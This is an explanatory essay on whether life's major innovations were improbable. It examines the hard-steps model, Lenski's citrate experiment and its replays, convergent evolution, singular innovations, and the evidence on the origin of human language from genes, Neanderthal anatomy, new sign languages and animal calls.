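Small, dim stars called red dwarfs provide another test. They can last about a trillion years, 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. Because the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, a planet that stayed habitable that long would have 40,000 times Earth's chance with two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times with four. If such planets were otherwise as suitable as Earth, almost all observers would live on them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that we are typical observers, so they predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable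 for complex life.

*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (Sandora, 2019) applies similar reasoning to other possible universes. If a planet's chance of life grew in proportion to its star's lifetime, as it would with a single hard step, most observers should live in universes with stronger gravity than ours. We would have about a 0.7% chance of finding gravity as weak as ours. This result assumes that a multiverse exists and that we are typical observers, so it is a much less direct test than finding out whether red dwarf planets can keep their atmospheres.

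## Whether evolution would repeat itself

The hard-steps model and its rival differ on whether the great innovations in Earth's history required luck or would have happened anyway once conditions allowed. Biologists can't rerun the planet's history to find out, but they can rerun small pieces of evolution in the laboratory and look for cases in nature where the same trait evolved more than once.

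In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past and letting it run again. He expected a very different living world each time, because every outcome depends on a long chain of earlier events, and a small change early in the chain can alter everything after it. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, replied that under natural selection "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited" (quoted in Blount, 2017, *Replaying Evolution*). The evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait. Image-forming eyes, for example, have evolved perhaps 40 times.

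Gould's argument concerns contingency, the dependence of an outcome on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty separates two claims people make with this word. One is that evolution is unpredictable, so populations with the same starting point can end up in different places. The other is that the outcome depends on the path taken to it. By contrast, a marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from many places, so its final position doesn't depend on its path. Biologists can test the first claim by starting identical populations and comparing them later, and the second by restarting one population from different points in its history. Richard Lenski's long experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has allowed both tests.

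### One flask in twelve

Lenski founded twelve populations in 1988 from a single strain, identical except for a harmless genetic marker. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.7 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze living samples that can be revived years later. The bacteria reproduce asexually and no others enter the flasks, so the populations can diverge only through mutation, natural selection and chance differences in which cells are transferred.

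The twelve populations have mostly evolved in parallel. Blount reports that by generation 60,000 they had all reached similar levels of fitness. All have evolved larger cells and faster growth on glucose, their food, and many of the same genes have accumulated mutations. This supports Conway Morris, though the conditions were as favourable to repetition as possible.

The broth also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe. Citrate helps the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* cannot feed on it when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to identify the species. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to do so, although each had gone through billions of mutations, far more than the number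 of possible single-letter changes to its DNA.

In January 2003 one flask turned much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused this before, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the new flask was cloudy too, full of *E. coli* growing on citrate. Frozen samples showed that citrate users already made up about 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500. After 30 years, this was still the only population with the trait (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). A biologist who had run only that flask might have concluded that *E. coli* reliably evolves the ability to grow on citrate within 15 years.

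### Replaying one population

In a 2008 paper, Blount, Chris Borland and Lenski considered two explanations for the switch. It might have required a very rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any flask, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it easier. Under the first explanation, bacteria from every stage of the population's history should be equally likely to evolve the trait again, but under the second, bacteria from later stages should do so more often.

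They revived bacteria that could not yet use citrate, taken from up to 14 points in the population's history, and ran three sets of replays. In the first, they repeated Lenski's daily transfers for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited for weeks.

| Replay | Trials | Trials that produced citrate users | Average starting generation of successes | Average expected if all stages were equal | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
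|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers | 72 | 4 | 31,750 | 24,917 | 0.9% |
| Plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,100 | 28,382 | 0.07% |
| Plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 27,563 | 22,571 | 8% |

All 17 successes came from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later, while 852 trials with earlier bacteria produced none. The largest experiment gave the weakest result, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 succeeded twice. If bacteria from every generation had the same chance of success, the combined results of the three experiments would be very unlikely, with a probability below 1 in 10,000.

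The size of the advantage is much less certain. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells made the switch, so Blount could only set an upper limit on the ancestral rate, 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. The rate in the later bacteria was about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, so the population's history at least roughly doubled the rate, and may have raised it far more. Even the higher rate is hundreds of times lower than the usual mutation rate for a single letter of DNA.

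According to later work, some cells had first adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product that other cells leaked into the broth. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same chemical pathway, so the acetate mutations had probably prepared them to use citrate too. Then an accidental duplication of DNA put the gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Without the last of the three acetate mutations, taking in citrate would have harmed the cell. Several other populations had acquired one or two of these mutations, but none had all three.

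This is contingency in Beatty's second sense, and it does not always make evolution unpredictable. A mutation may help only cells that already carry another one, yet every population may still acquire both. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in one experiment.

### The same trait in nine weeks

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations and most within 100. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, the researchers added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, then left the bacteria for a week instead of a day before moving them to fresh broth. Any cell that could use citrate therefore had several days with almost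 no competition.

In one nine-week series, Van Hofwegen and colleagues used citrate at the same concentration as Lenski. Citrate users appeared in 15 of 16 flasks of a common laboratory strain, in 4 of 12 flasks of a second strain, and in 6 of 12 flasks of the strain Lenski had started with. The DNA changes were similar in kind to those in Lenski's population. They concluded that the rarity of the trait was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

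Their data may explain why daily transfers matter so much. When they moved new mutants to fresh citrate broth, the bacteria took four to seven days to start growing. In Lenski's flasks, such mutants would have had only a day before the next transfer. The first citrate users in his experiment also grew very poorly on citrate, and their share of the population fell from 19% to about 1% before an improved version took over. Leon and colleagues argue that a lineage had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition subsided.

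Sandwalk (2016), a biology blog, reported that Blount and Lenski had responded in an essay on Lenski's blog. Blount later summarized their answer, saying that the trait usually requires long periods of intense selection of a kind that *E. coli* does not normally encounter in the laboratory or in nature. This is a fair reply to the charge that the replays were misleading, because the replays compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions and the late ones did better. But with this answer Blount also concedes that bacteria without that history can evolve the trait if the conditions are right.

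The longer wait explains only part of the difference, because Blount's plates also left ancestral cells with only citrate for weeks, and none of them switched to eating it. The food also mattered. Van Hofwegen and colleagues had six successes with Lenski's original strain, five in flasks with glycerol and only one in flasks with glucose, the sugar Lenski used.

Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called the dispute more a matter of semantics than science. Roth and Maisnier-Patin, in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, thought the speed of the new results might require reinterpreting "historical contingency". The difference is more than semantic for estimating how probable the trait is, because Lenski's flasks suggest about 1 chance in 12 over tens of thousands of generations, while the 2016 flasks suggest about 1 in 2 over nine weeks for the same strain of bacteria.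 Each figure is correct, but only for its own conditions. Earth's history is also a trial under one set of conditions, and its long waits may reflect those conditions, as Mills and colleagues propose for oxygen.

### Lizards on four islands

Islands are the closest natural equivalent to Lenski's flasks. Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied anoles, small insect-eating lizards, on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. The anoles on each island have divided up the habitat in much the same way, and those that live in the same part of it look strikingly alike from island to island. Those that run along the ground have long legs and small toe pads, and those that live on twigs have short legs and short tails.

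In 1998 Losos and colleagues found that the same set of anole types had evolved separately on each island, rather than each type evolving once and then spreading. Their evidence was that a twig anole's closest relatives are usually other kinds of anole on its own island, not twig anoles on other islands. Blount mentions similar patterns among Hawaiian spiders, African cichlid fish and Canadian sticklebacks, and takes them as proof that Gould was wrong to think that evolution is completely unrepeatable.

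Blount also points out that we lack a full record of how the anoles evolved and can't change their history to see what would have happened otherwise. Biochemists can partly overcome both problems for some proteins. Joseph Thornton and colleagues used the proteins of living species to infer the sequences of ancient hormone receptors, then made those receptors in the laboratory. One that existed about 440 million years ago responded to several hormones. By about 420 million years ago, its descendant responded only to cortisol, which helps regulate metabolism and stress.

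Five mutations had changed the receptor's sensitivity, but when Thornton's team put them into the older receptor, it stopped responding to any hormone. It worked only after they added two more mutations, which alone did not affect hormone sensitivity. Michael Harms, a member of the team, later found that no other mutations could have replaced those two. Natural selection could not have favoured them because of a change that had not happened yet. The ancient sequences are inferred, and so few proteins have had their history worked out in such detail that it is hard to say how typical this one is.

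### Innovations with no known repeats

The innovations central to Carter's argument, such as complex cells, have no obvious counterparts elsewhere in the tree of life. An evolutionary singularity is an innovation that appears to have arisen only once, and biologists have usually inferred that such innovations are improbable. Mills and colleagues describe two other possible explanations. The first lineage to gain an innovation may prevent others from gaining it (an incumbency effect), or the innovation may have arisen several times, but the other lineages died out without leaving recognisable traces.

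Uniqueness can be strong evidence that a recent innovation is rare, but it is almost no evidence for a very old one, because traces of other origins may have been lost. Suppose that an old innovation arose in five lineages, that each had a 20% chance of leaving traces we could recognise today, and that at least one did. The chance of finding traces of exactly one is then about 61%. If there had been only one origin, the chance would be 100%, so finding just one favours a single origin over five by a Bayes factor of about 1.6. If the innovation is recent and each lineage had a 90% chance of leaving traces, the factor is about 2,200.

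In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved more than once. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* lists the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language among the unique ones. The repeated ones included eyes, ears and the injection of venom. Live Science reported that most of the unique innovations, apart from human language, were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones had appeared much later. We should expect this pattern if evidence of many repeats has been lost over time.

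Vermeij also looked at recent innovations that are known to have evolved repeatedly, such as a tooth on the shells of some predatory sea snails. Of the groups that had gained such an innovation and have a fossil record, between 50% and 75% contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out, so if these groups had lived a billion years ago, we might know only of the one that happened to become large.

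In 1986, John Barrow and Frank Tipler tried to rule out this kind of loss by arguing that a trait that depends on many genes is unlikely to disappear from a lineage without leaving signs in its descendants. This argument works only for lineages that survive, because extinct ones have no descendants to examine.

The age pattern has other possible explanations. The genetic code had to come early because everything later was built on it, and older innovations have had more time to shut out competitors. The count also depends on how narrowly people define an innovation. Multicellular organisms have evolved dozens of times, and complex ones, such as animals, land plants and kelp, have evolved at least five times. Only animals combine a complex body with cells that can swallow other cells, so their origin is unique under that narrow definition but not under the broader ones.

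### The amoeba *Paulinella*

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* provides the kind of case Vermeij's argument requires, in which a supposedly unique event turned out to have happened twice. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of plants and algae took in bacteria whose descendants became their photosynthetic organelles. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* has similar structures, but its ancestors acquired them from a different lineage of bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. The amoeba makes some of the proteins these structures need and sends them in, which is typical of a true organelle.

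Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues point out that if photosynthetic *Paulinella* had lived and died out in the Precambrian, more than 540 million years ago, nobody could have recognised its fossils as a second origin.

*Paulinella* also counts against a complete incumbency effect, since it acquired its organelles in a world already full of algae, though competition may still explain why it has so few species. But it shows only that complex cells and photosynthetic bacteria, once both existed, could combine twice. It is no evidence that complex cells or photosynthesis were likely to evolve.

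### How the first can keep out the rest

The best-studied example of incumbency is phototrophy, the capture of energy from light, which arose exactly twice. Some organisms use chlorophyll, and many microbes use a much simpler protein that contains retinal. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, modelled how well each works at different brightnesses. Chlorophyll systems get more energy from each unit of light and do better in dim light, while retinal systems get more energy from each unit of protein and do better in bright light. The brightest light in the model is roughly equatorial sunlight, and the two systems do equally well at about a twentieth of that brightness.

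A new light-harvesting system would start out inefficient, so at any brightness it would lose to one of the two established systems, which use retinal and chlorophyll. Burnetti and colleagues conclude that light-harvesting may be fairly easy to evolve even though it has arisen only twice. They explain the second origin by arguing that retinal systems probably came first and could not power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter. Even a poor chlorophyll system could do that, which gave it a use that retinal systems lacked.

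The model gives good reason to think that a third light-harvesting system would struggle, and its crossover point fits the light levels at which each pigment is most common in the ocean. But the claim that light-harvesting is easy to evolve depends on third systems repeatedly appearing, which the model does not show.

A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Photosynthetic microbes released oxygen, which may have made later origins of life impossible, even if the first one was easy.

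Researchers disagree about which explanation fits complex cells. Such cells most likely began when a bacterium came to live inside a host from another group of microbes, the archaea. Vermeij suggested that several such partnerships produced something like a complex cell, and that only one has living descendants. Mills and colleagues add that many fossils from the middle of the Proterozoic eon (2.5 to 0.54 billion years ago) are hard to classify and might come from other partnerships. Booth and Doolittle also proposed several lineages of near-complex cells, but they call the idea that our own ancestors drove the others to extinction "ecologically naive". Burnetti and colleagues say it is unclear whether the first complex cells kept later ones from evolving or whether complex cells were simply hard to evolve.

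*Paulinella* is evidence that photosynthetic organelles evolved more than once, but no fossil or living species has yet provided similar evidence for complex cells. All three explanations lead us to expect one surviving lineage, so finding only one does little to help us choose between them.

### Whether the repeats are independent

Convergence is weaker evidence than a simple count suggests because related lineages start with much the same genes and bodies. The cases are therefore not fully independent, just as several surveys of one universe are not. *Functional innovation promotes diversification of form* finds that a spring-loaded jaw evolved seven to ten times, on different continents, within a single genus of ants. Each time, small changes to the mouthparts were enough. The jaw is evidently easy for that kind of ant to evolve, but the genus is only one instance of that kind of ant arising.

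The chance of finding a trait on another planet is a product of two numbers:

chance of the trait = chance of a suitable ancestor × chance of the trait given that ancestor

Repeated evolution among relatives is evidence only of how likely a trait is to evolve once a suitable ancestor exists. If eight out of ten related lineages evolve the trait, that probability may be about 80%. But if a suitable ancestor arises on one planet in a million, the trait will still appear on fewer than one in a million. Likewise, the anoles show what tends to happen to an anole on a Caribbean island, but not whether lizards were bound to evolve.

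Some evidence suggests that relatedness affects whether evolution repeats itself. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that species under similar selection are less likely to converge the more distantly related they are, because their starting points differ more. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes a study by Conte and colleagues, which found that repeated adaptation through the same genetic processes is less common among more distantly related lineages. Vermeij also found fewer repeats in the distant past, but attributed this to gaps in the record. The two conclusions may differ because Conte and colleagues looked for the same genetic causes, while Vermeij looked for similar traits, which different genes can produce.

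The best reply to the objection comes from lineages that have been separate for as long as possible. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, gives examples from bacteria and archaea, whose last common ancestor lived near the beginning of life's history. Both groups evolved a rotating motor that drives a whip-like tail, and both evolved similar ways of living in very hot or very salty water. Problem-solving in octopuses and crows is a less extreme example, since their common ancestor lived more recently and was probably something like a small worm.

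These cases make it hard to attribute convergence to close kinship. But even bacteria and archaea share an ancestor, the last universal common ancestor, from which they inherited the same genetic code and many of the same proteins. All the convergence on Earth is therefore evidence about what happens to life that begins with cells of that kind, and biologists have no second example from which to learn how often life begins that way.

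## The single origin of human language

Early language left even fewer traces than the first complex cells did. Sounds and gestures do not fossilise, and the oldest writing is only about 5,000 years old. Humans are the only living species known to have language, but this may be partly because other lineages that may have had it, such as the Neanderthals, died out.

The Linguistic Society of Paris forbade its members to submit papers on the origin of language, in a rule that Quintili (2016) dates to 8 March 1866 in *The Prehistory of Protolanguage’s Notion*. The same article of its rules, reproduced in *Notes to Information* (Adriaans, 2023), also excluded proposals for a universal language. London's Philological Society followed in 1873, according to *Language → languaging* (Andresen, 2014). The bans did not end the speculation. *Ludwig Noiré and the Debate on Language Origins in the 19th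 Century* (D’Alonzo, 2016) cites a historian who counts the 19th century among the most fruitful in the history of the question.

The societies had reason to be impatient. Some scholars thought that words began as imitations of animal noises, others that they began as cries of pain or joy. Noiré, a German philosopher, traced them to the sounds people make when they work together. Each of these theories accounts for language, so the existence of language has a likelihood of about 1 under each, and the Bayes factor between any two of them is about 1. Archaeological evidence does little to distinguish them. *The mystery of language evolution* points out that people could have made complex stone tools, controlled fire and buried their dead without having modern minds.

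Since then researchers have looked for better evidence in genes, bones and the sounds of living languages. They have had to withdraw or heavily revise several of their best-known conclusions.

### The gene that seemed to date language

In a British family known as KE, about half the members have severe difficulty articulating speech and problems with grammar. The affected members carry a mutation in a gene called FOXP2. Enard and colleagues (2002) compared the protein this gene encodes in humans and other animals. Only one of its amino acids had changed in the roughly 130 million years of evolution that separate the mouse from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Two more had changed in the human lineage in the 5 or 6 million years since.

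They then looked for a selective sweep, in which a useful mutation spreads quickly and the DNA around it spreads too, replacing the other versions in the population. Soon after a sweep, nearly everyone has the same stretch of DNA, and any new variants in it are still rare. A statistic called Tajima's D is negative when a sample contains more rare variants than expected.

Enard and colleagues sequenced 14,063 letters of DNA next to the two changes in 20 people, seven of them African. They found 47 variable positions, and at 31 of these only one of the 40 chromosomes differed from the rest. D was −2.20, a value that chance would produce about twice in 1,000 samples from a population of constant size. Population growth also produces many rare variants, but it affects all genes, and only one of 313 other human genes had a lower D. Enard and colleagues concluded that the sweep had ended within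 the last 200,000 years, around or after the time modern humans appeared, so the gene seemed to provide a date for proficient speech.

In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found both changes in Neanderthals, whose ancestors had separated from ours long before. A sweep confined to *Homo sapiens* could not explain that, so Krause's team moved the sweep back to before the separation. *Linkage Disequilibrium Extends Across Putative Selected Sites in FOXP2* (2009) instead dated the sweep's start to as recently as 42,000 years ago.

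Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) were the first to repeat the original test on a large sample, in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*. They compared FOXP2 with stretches of the same length elsewhere in the genome, using 53 complete genomes from around the world.

| Sample | Average D elsewhere | D for FOXP2 | Among the lowest 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | −0.76 | −1.31 | Yes |
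| Africans only | −0.43 | −0.57 | No |
| Non-Africans only | −0.16 | −0.66 | No |

About three quarters of the combined sample was non-African, roughly as in 2002. A variant common in Africa and absent elsewhere will look rare in such a mixture. When Atkinson and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, the signal disappeared, and a second, larger collection of genomes gave the same pattern. Falling among the lowest 5% is also weak evidence by itself, because one gene in 20 does so by definition.

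They removed the main evidence for a recent sweep but did not prove that none took place. In the larger collection, the stretch of DNA that Enard's team had sequenced still had an unusually low D among non-Africans, and D varied widely with the length of the stretch examined. A test for older selection was inconclusive.

FOXP2 still matters for speech. *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* describes further patients with damaged copies and laboratory evidence of what the damage does. But a gene that people need for speech may have little to do with why humans speak and chimpanzees don't. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* tested 13 common variants in 812 people and found no link with language ability. *Accelerated FoxP2 Evolution in Echolocating Bats* reports that the gene has also changed unusually fast in bats, so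 fast change need not be related to speech.

In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) studied a newer candidate, a variant of the gene NOVA1 that Neanderthals lacked. All but six of 650,058 human sequences have the variant, and mice engineered to carry it make different calls. One test for an ancient selective sweep gave a result with a 4.6% probability of arising by chance, which Tajima and colleagues call only suggestive because they ran several tests.

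Other geneticists have stopped looking for a single gene. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, examined regions that make up less than 0.1% of the genome and changed rapidly after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Among 350 children, variants in these regions explained about 4% of the differences in how well they repeated sentences, slightly more than the rest of the genome did. Most of this change happened before our ancestors separated from those of Neanderthals, so if the result holds up, part of the genetic basis of language is more than 600,000 years old.

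### What a Neanderthal could say

In 1971 Philip Lieberman and Edmund Crelin tried to work out the speech of a Neanderthal from one skull, found at La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France. As Lieberman explains in *On the Evolution of Human Language*, the base of the skull and the jaw resembled a newborn's more than an adult's. A newborn has a high larynx and a tongue that lies almost entirely in the mouth, so they reconstructed the Neanderthal's throat the same way. They then used a computer model to find which vowels such a throat could make.

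They tried to get the model as close as possible to the vowels in "see", "ma" and "boot", and compared the results with recordings of 76 English speakers. The model never reached any of the three vowels, even when they pushed the tongue further than they thought realistic. Listeners use these vowels to judge the size of a speaker's vocal tract, which helps them decode rapid speech. Lieberman concluded that a Neanderthal "would be incapable of speaking any human language".

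A linguist in the audience, Catford, objected that some languages of the north-west Caucasus have only one, two or three distinct vowels. Lieberman replied that their speakers still produce the extreme vowels next to certain consonants. But even a Neanderthal who could not make those vowels might have had a language, since the sign languages of deaf people are complete languages without vowels. Lieberman thought Neanderthals probably combined gestures with simple vocal signals.

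Later critics mostly attacked the reconstruction of the throat. *On the antiquity of language* lists studies showing that the height of the larynx cannot be safely inferred from the skull. Many mammals also lower the larynx when they call, so its resting position is a poor guide to the sounds they can make. A rival group led by Louis-Jean Boë modelled a Neanderthal throat and found a nearly modern range of vowels, but other researchers called that model circular. Hopponen points out that the two sides reconstructed the same skull differently. They therefore disagreed about the assumptions used to fill in the missing soft tissue.

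In 1983, archaeologists at Kebara Cave in Israel unearthed a Neanderthal skeleton, about 60,000 years old, with its hyoid preserved. The hyoid is a small bone in the throat that anchors the tongue and supports the larynx. The find seemed to be useful evidence because the Neanderthal bone looks almost exactly like ours, whereas a chimpanzee's has a large hollow swelling. But *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics* stresses that a baby's hyoid has the same general shape as an adult's, although the bone moves down the throat during childhood. The shape therefore cannot show how high the Neanderthal's hyoid sat.

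In *Micro-Biomechanics of the Kebara 2 Hyoid and Its Implications for Speech*, D'Anastasio, Wroe and colleagues (2013) looked inside the bone instead, because bone remodels in response to the forces on it. They built computer models of the Kebara hyoid and the hyoids of three modern men, and applied the same muscle forces to each. The average stress was 6.3 units in the Neanderthal hyoid and 6.4, 8.9 and 10.8 in the modern ones. They inferred that Neanderthals used the bone much as we do, which they said was consistent with speech but did not prove it.

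A Bayes factor for this evidence is hard to estimate because it depends on how often a human-like species that did not speak would have a hyoid like this one. D'Anastasio and colleagues included no chimpanzee or bonobo for comparison. If swallowing and breathing shape the inside of the bone as much as speech does, a hyoid like this one is about as likely in a species that did not speak as in one that did.

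*The vocal tract as a time machine* says the original claim "did not age well", because newer models suggest that the tongue and lips can make up for a high larynx. A 2025 review, *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, still defends part of Lieberman's theory. It cites a repeat of his macaque work, which confirmed that macaques' throats cannot produce the full human range of vowels. The anatomy now gives no good reason to rule out speech in Neanderthals, but it does not prove that they spoke.

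### Counting sounds outwards from Africa

Quentin Atkinson, a psychologist (not the Elizabeth Atkinson who led the FOXP2 study), looked for traces of the origin in living languages. Genetic diversity declines with distance from Africa because each group that moved on carried only part of the diversity of the group it left. In *Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model of Language Expansion from Africa* (2011), he proposed that the same had happened to phonemes, the sounds that speakers of a language use to tell words apart. Some languages of southern Africa have more than 100 phonemes, while Hawaiian has 13.

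In a sample of 504 languages, the number of phonemes fell with distance from Africa, and the best-fitting starting point was in central or southern Africa. Distance explained about 19% of the variation after adjustment for the number of speakers.

The inference depends on small groups losing sounds and not getting them back. But unlike genes, which children inherit from their parents, sounds can also come from neighbours, as when Zulu and Xhosa acquired clicks from other languages of southern Africa. Languages can also develop new sounds, including tones, within centuries, so it is doubtful that any loss from 50,000 years ago would still be visible.

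Another problem was that the database sorted languages into a few broad classes for vowels, consonants and tones, and Atkinson gave the three equal weight. A language with many tones could therefore score highly even with few consonants. In a 2012 reply in *Science*, Michael Cysouw, Dan Dediu and Steven Moran called the result an artefact of unsuitable data, a biased method and unjustified assumptions. In *A comparison of worldwide phonemic and genetic variation in human populations* (2015), Nicole Creanza and colleagues examined 2,082 languages and found that the number of phonemes did not follow the predicted pattern. Even if confirmed, the pattern would mainly have shown how languages spread, since people could have been talking for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone left Africa.

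### One mutation for grammar

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky begin with the claim that the core of grammar is a single operation, Merge, which combines two items into a set. It turns "the" and "book" into {the, book}, and adding "bought" gives {bought, {the, book}}. Speakers can apply Merge to its own results, so there is no longest sentence.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, set out the evolutionary argument in Berwick and Chomsky's book *Why Only Us*. Only modern humans have Merge, and nobody can have half of it. It arose after our species did and before people left Africa, a window of roughly 100,000 years. That is too short for several mutations to appear and spread, so one mutation must have been responsible. The first person to have it would have had no one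 to talk to, but Berwick and Chomsky think that Merge first helped people to think.

The dates are open to question. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, argue that the capacity for language is at least 135,000 years old, because human populations began to divide then and all their descendants have it. This gives only the latest date by which the capacity could have arisen. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* uses the same reasoning to reach the same date for music, as it would for any inherited ability that all human groups share.

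de Boer and colleagues accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and asked whether one large mutation is really more probable than several smaller ones. The answer depends on how often a mutation of a given benefit arises and how often it then spreads to everyone. Most new mutations disappear by chance, even useful ones. By their formula, a mutation that doubles the number of surviving children has about a 49% chance of spreading to everyone, while one that adds 3% has about a 3% chance. Large mutations do much better once they exist.

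But they are extremely rare. Theory and some experiments suggest that the benefits of new helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which each further increase in size makes a mutation less common by the same proportion. De Boer's team set the average benefit at 1/30. The chance that a helpful mutation at least doubles the number of children is then

e^(−30), or about 1 in 10 trillion

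With these figures, smaller mutations that spread add about 6% each on average, so roughly 15 of them provide the same total benefit. In almost every simulation, at least one step added between 10% and 40%. The team concluded that a moderate number of medium-sized steps is far more likely than a single leap.

The 1/30 comes from a small set of measurements on viruses, which pointed to values between 1/53 and 1/37. The team rounded up to avoid a bias against large mutations, but nobody knows how well viruses represent people. The result also depends on the assumption that Merge was enormously useful from the start. If it gave its first owners an advantage of only 5%, more than a fifth of helpful mutations would be at least that large, and one that escaped early extinction could spread to most of a population of 15,000 within about 10,000 years. The calculation therefore counts heavily against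 a single mutation with a huge immediate benefit, but much less against one with a modest benefit. However, a modest benefit would be harder to connect with the sudden revolution in human behaviour that led Berwick and Chomsky to think the change was abrupt.

Berwick and Chomsky defended their view in *All or nothing* (2019), which appeared two months before de Boer's paper and so does not address its calculation. They were answering Pedro Martins and Cedric Boeckx, who argue in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that an operation with no parts can still have evolved in stages. Martins and Boeckx suggested that people could first combine separate items, as in {the, book}, and later became able to move an item from inside a phrase, as English speakers do with "what" in a question. Berwick and Chomsky reply that both abilities are special cases of Merge with an extra restriction,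 so the proposal adds complications and still needs Merge to appear in one step.

That is a fair objection to one particular sequence. But they also agree that the simplicity of an operation does not determine how many evolutionary steps it took, and that many steps came before Merge. These concessions leave little support for inferring a single mutation from a simple grammar. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* goes further and argues that Merge looks indivisible only because linguists use one word for several separate properties of syntax.

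### Languages with a known beginning

Researchers cannot observe the first language, but they have watched new ones begin. Before the late 1970s most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. In 1977 a school in Managua brought together about 50 deaf children, and more arrived each year. Teachers tried to teach them Spanish through lip-reading, with little success. Meanwhile the children combined the gestures they had used at home, and younger pupils developed this shared system into Nicaraguan Sign Language.

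For *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004), Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked 30 signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a street. Signers from the earliest years at the school mostly showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture while speaking. Signers who arrived later usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. They had broken the event into units that they could use in other sentences, and they had not learned to do this from adults.

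Another sign language arose within about 70 years in Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin village in Israel. Wendy Sandler and colleagues reported in 2005 that its second generation regularly put the verb after the object, unlike speakers of the Arabic and Hebrew around them. The group's later work found that the language did not yet have an equivalent of phonemes, the small stock of meaningless sounds that make up spoken words. Apparently, some features of language can develop in one or two generations while others take longer.

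These languages are several cases of a language beginning, but the people who created them had brains inherited from more than 100,000 years of ancestors with language. The cases are evidence of how readily modern humans create a language, just as the Caribbean anoles are evidence of what happens to an anole on an island, but they can't show how likely a brain capable of language was to evolve. The children also had hearing relatives and teachers who already communicated with them, if poorly.

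### Made-up words passed from person to person

Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith wanted to know how much structure arises in a language just because each generation learns it from the last. For *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), they invented random names for 27 pictures combining three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. A volunteer studied the names of about half the pictures and then had to name all 27. The next person learned from those answers, and so on through chains of ten people.

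The languages became easier to learn, at first by losing words. In one chain only five words were left, and one of them covered everything that moved horizontally. In a second experiment, the researchers removed names that stood for more than one picture before passing them on. The words then developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, so people could correctly name pictures they had never studied. None of the volunteers had set out to design this system, and they did not know that their answers would go to someone else.

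This result weakens the argument that grammar must come from a special mutation, because repeated learning can produce some of its structure. But all the volunteers already spoke a language built from reusable parts, and they may have carried that habit into the experiment. The researchers also chose pictures that divide neatly into shape, colour and movement, and their filter kept the words distinct. In later experiments, pairs of people had to understand each other, and communication kept the words distinct without the filter.

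### Bonobos, whales and birds

Animals provide evidence from outside human language. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos*, analysed 700 recordings and noted more than 300 features of the situation for each one. They used these features to estimate what each call meant, and found four kinds of call pair whose meaning was related to the meanings of its parts. In three of these, one call changed the meaning of the other instead of just adding to it. Bonobos and humans are close relatives and may have inherited this ability from a common ancestor. If so, the finding is evidence that part of language is old, but not that it evolved twice.

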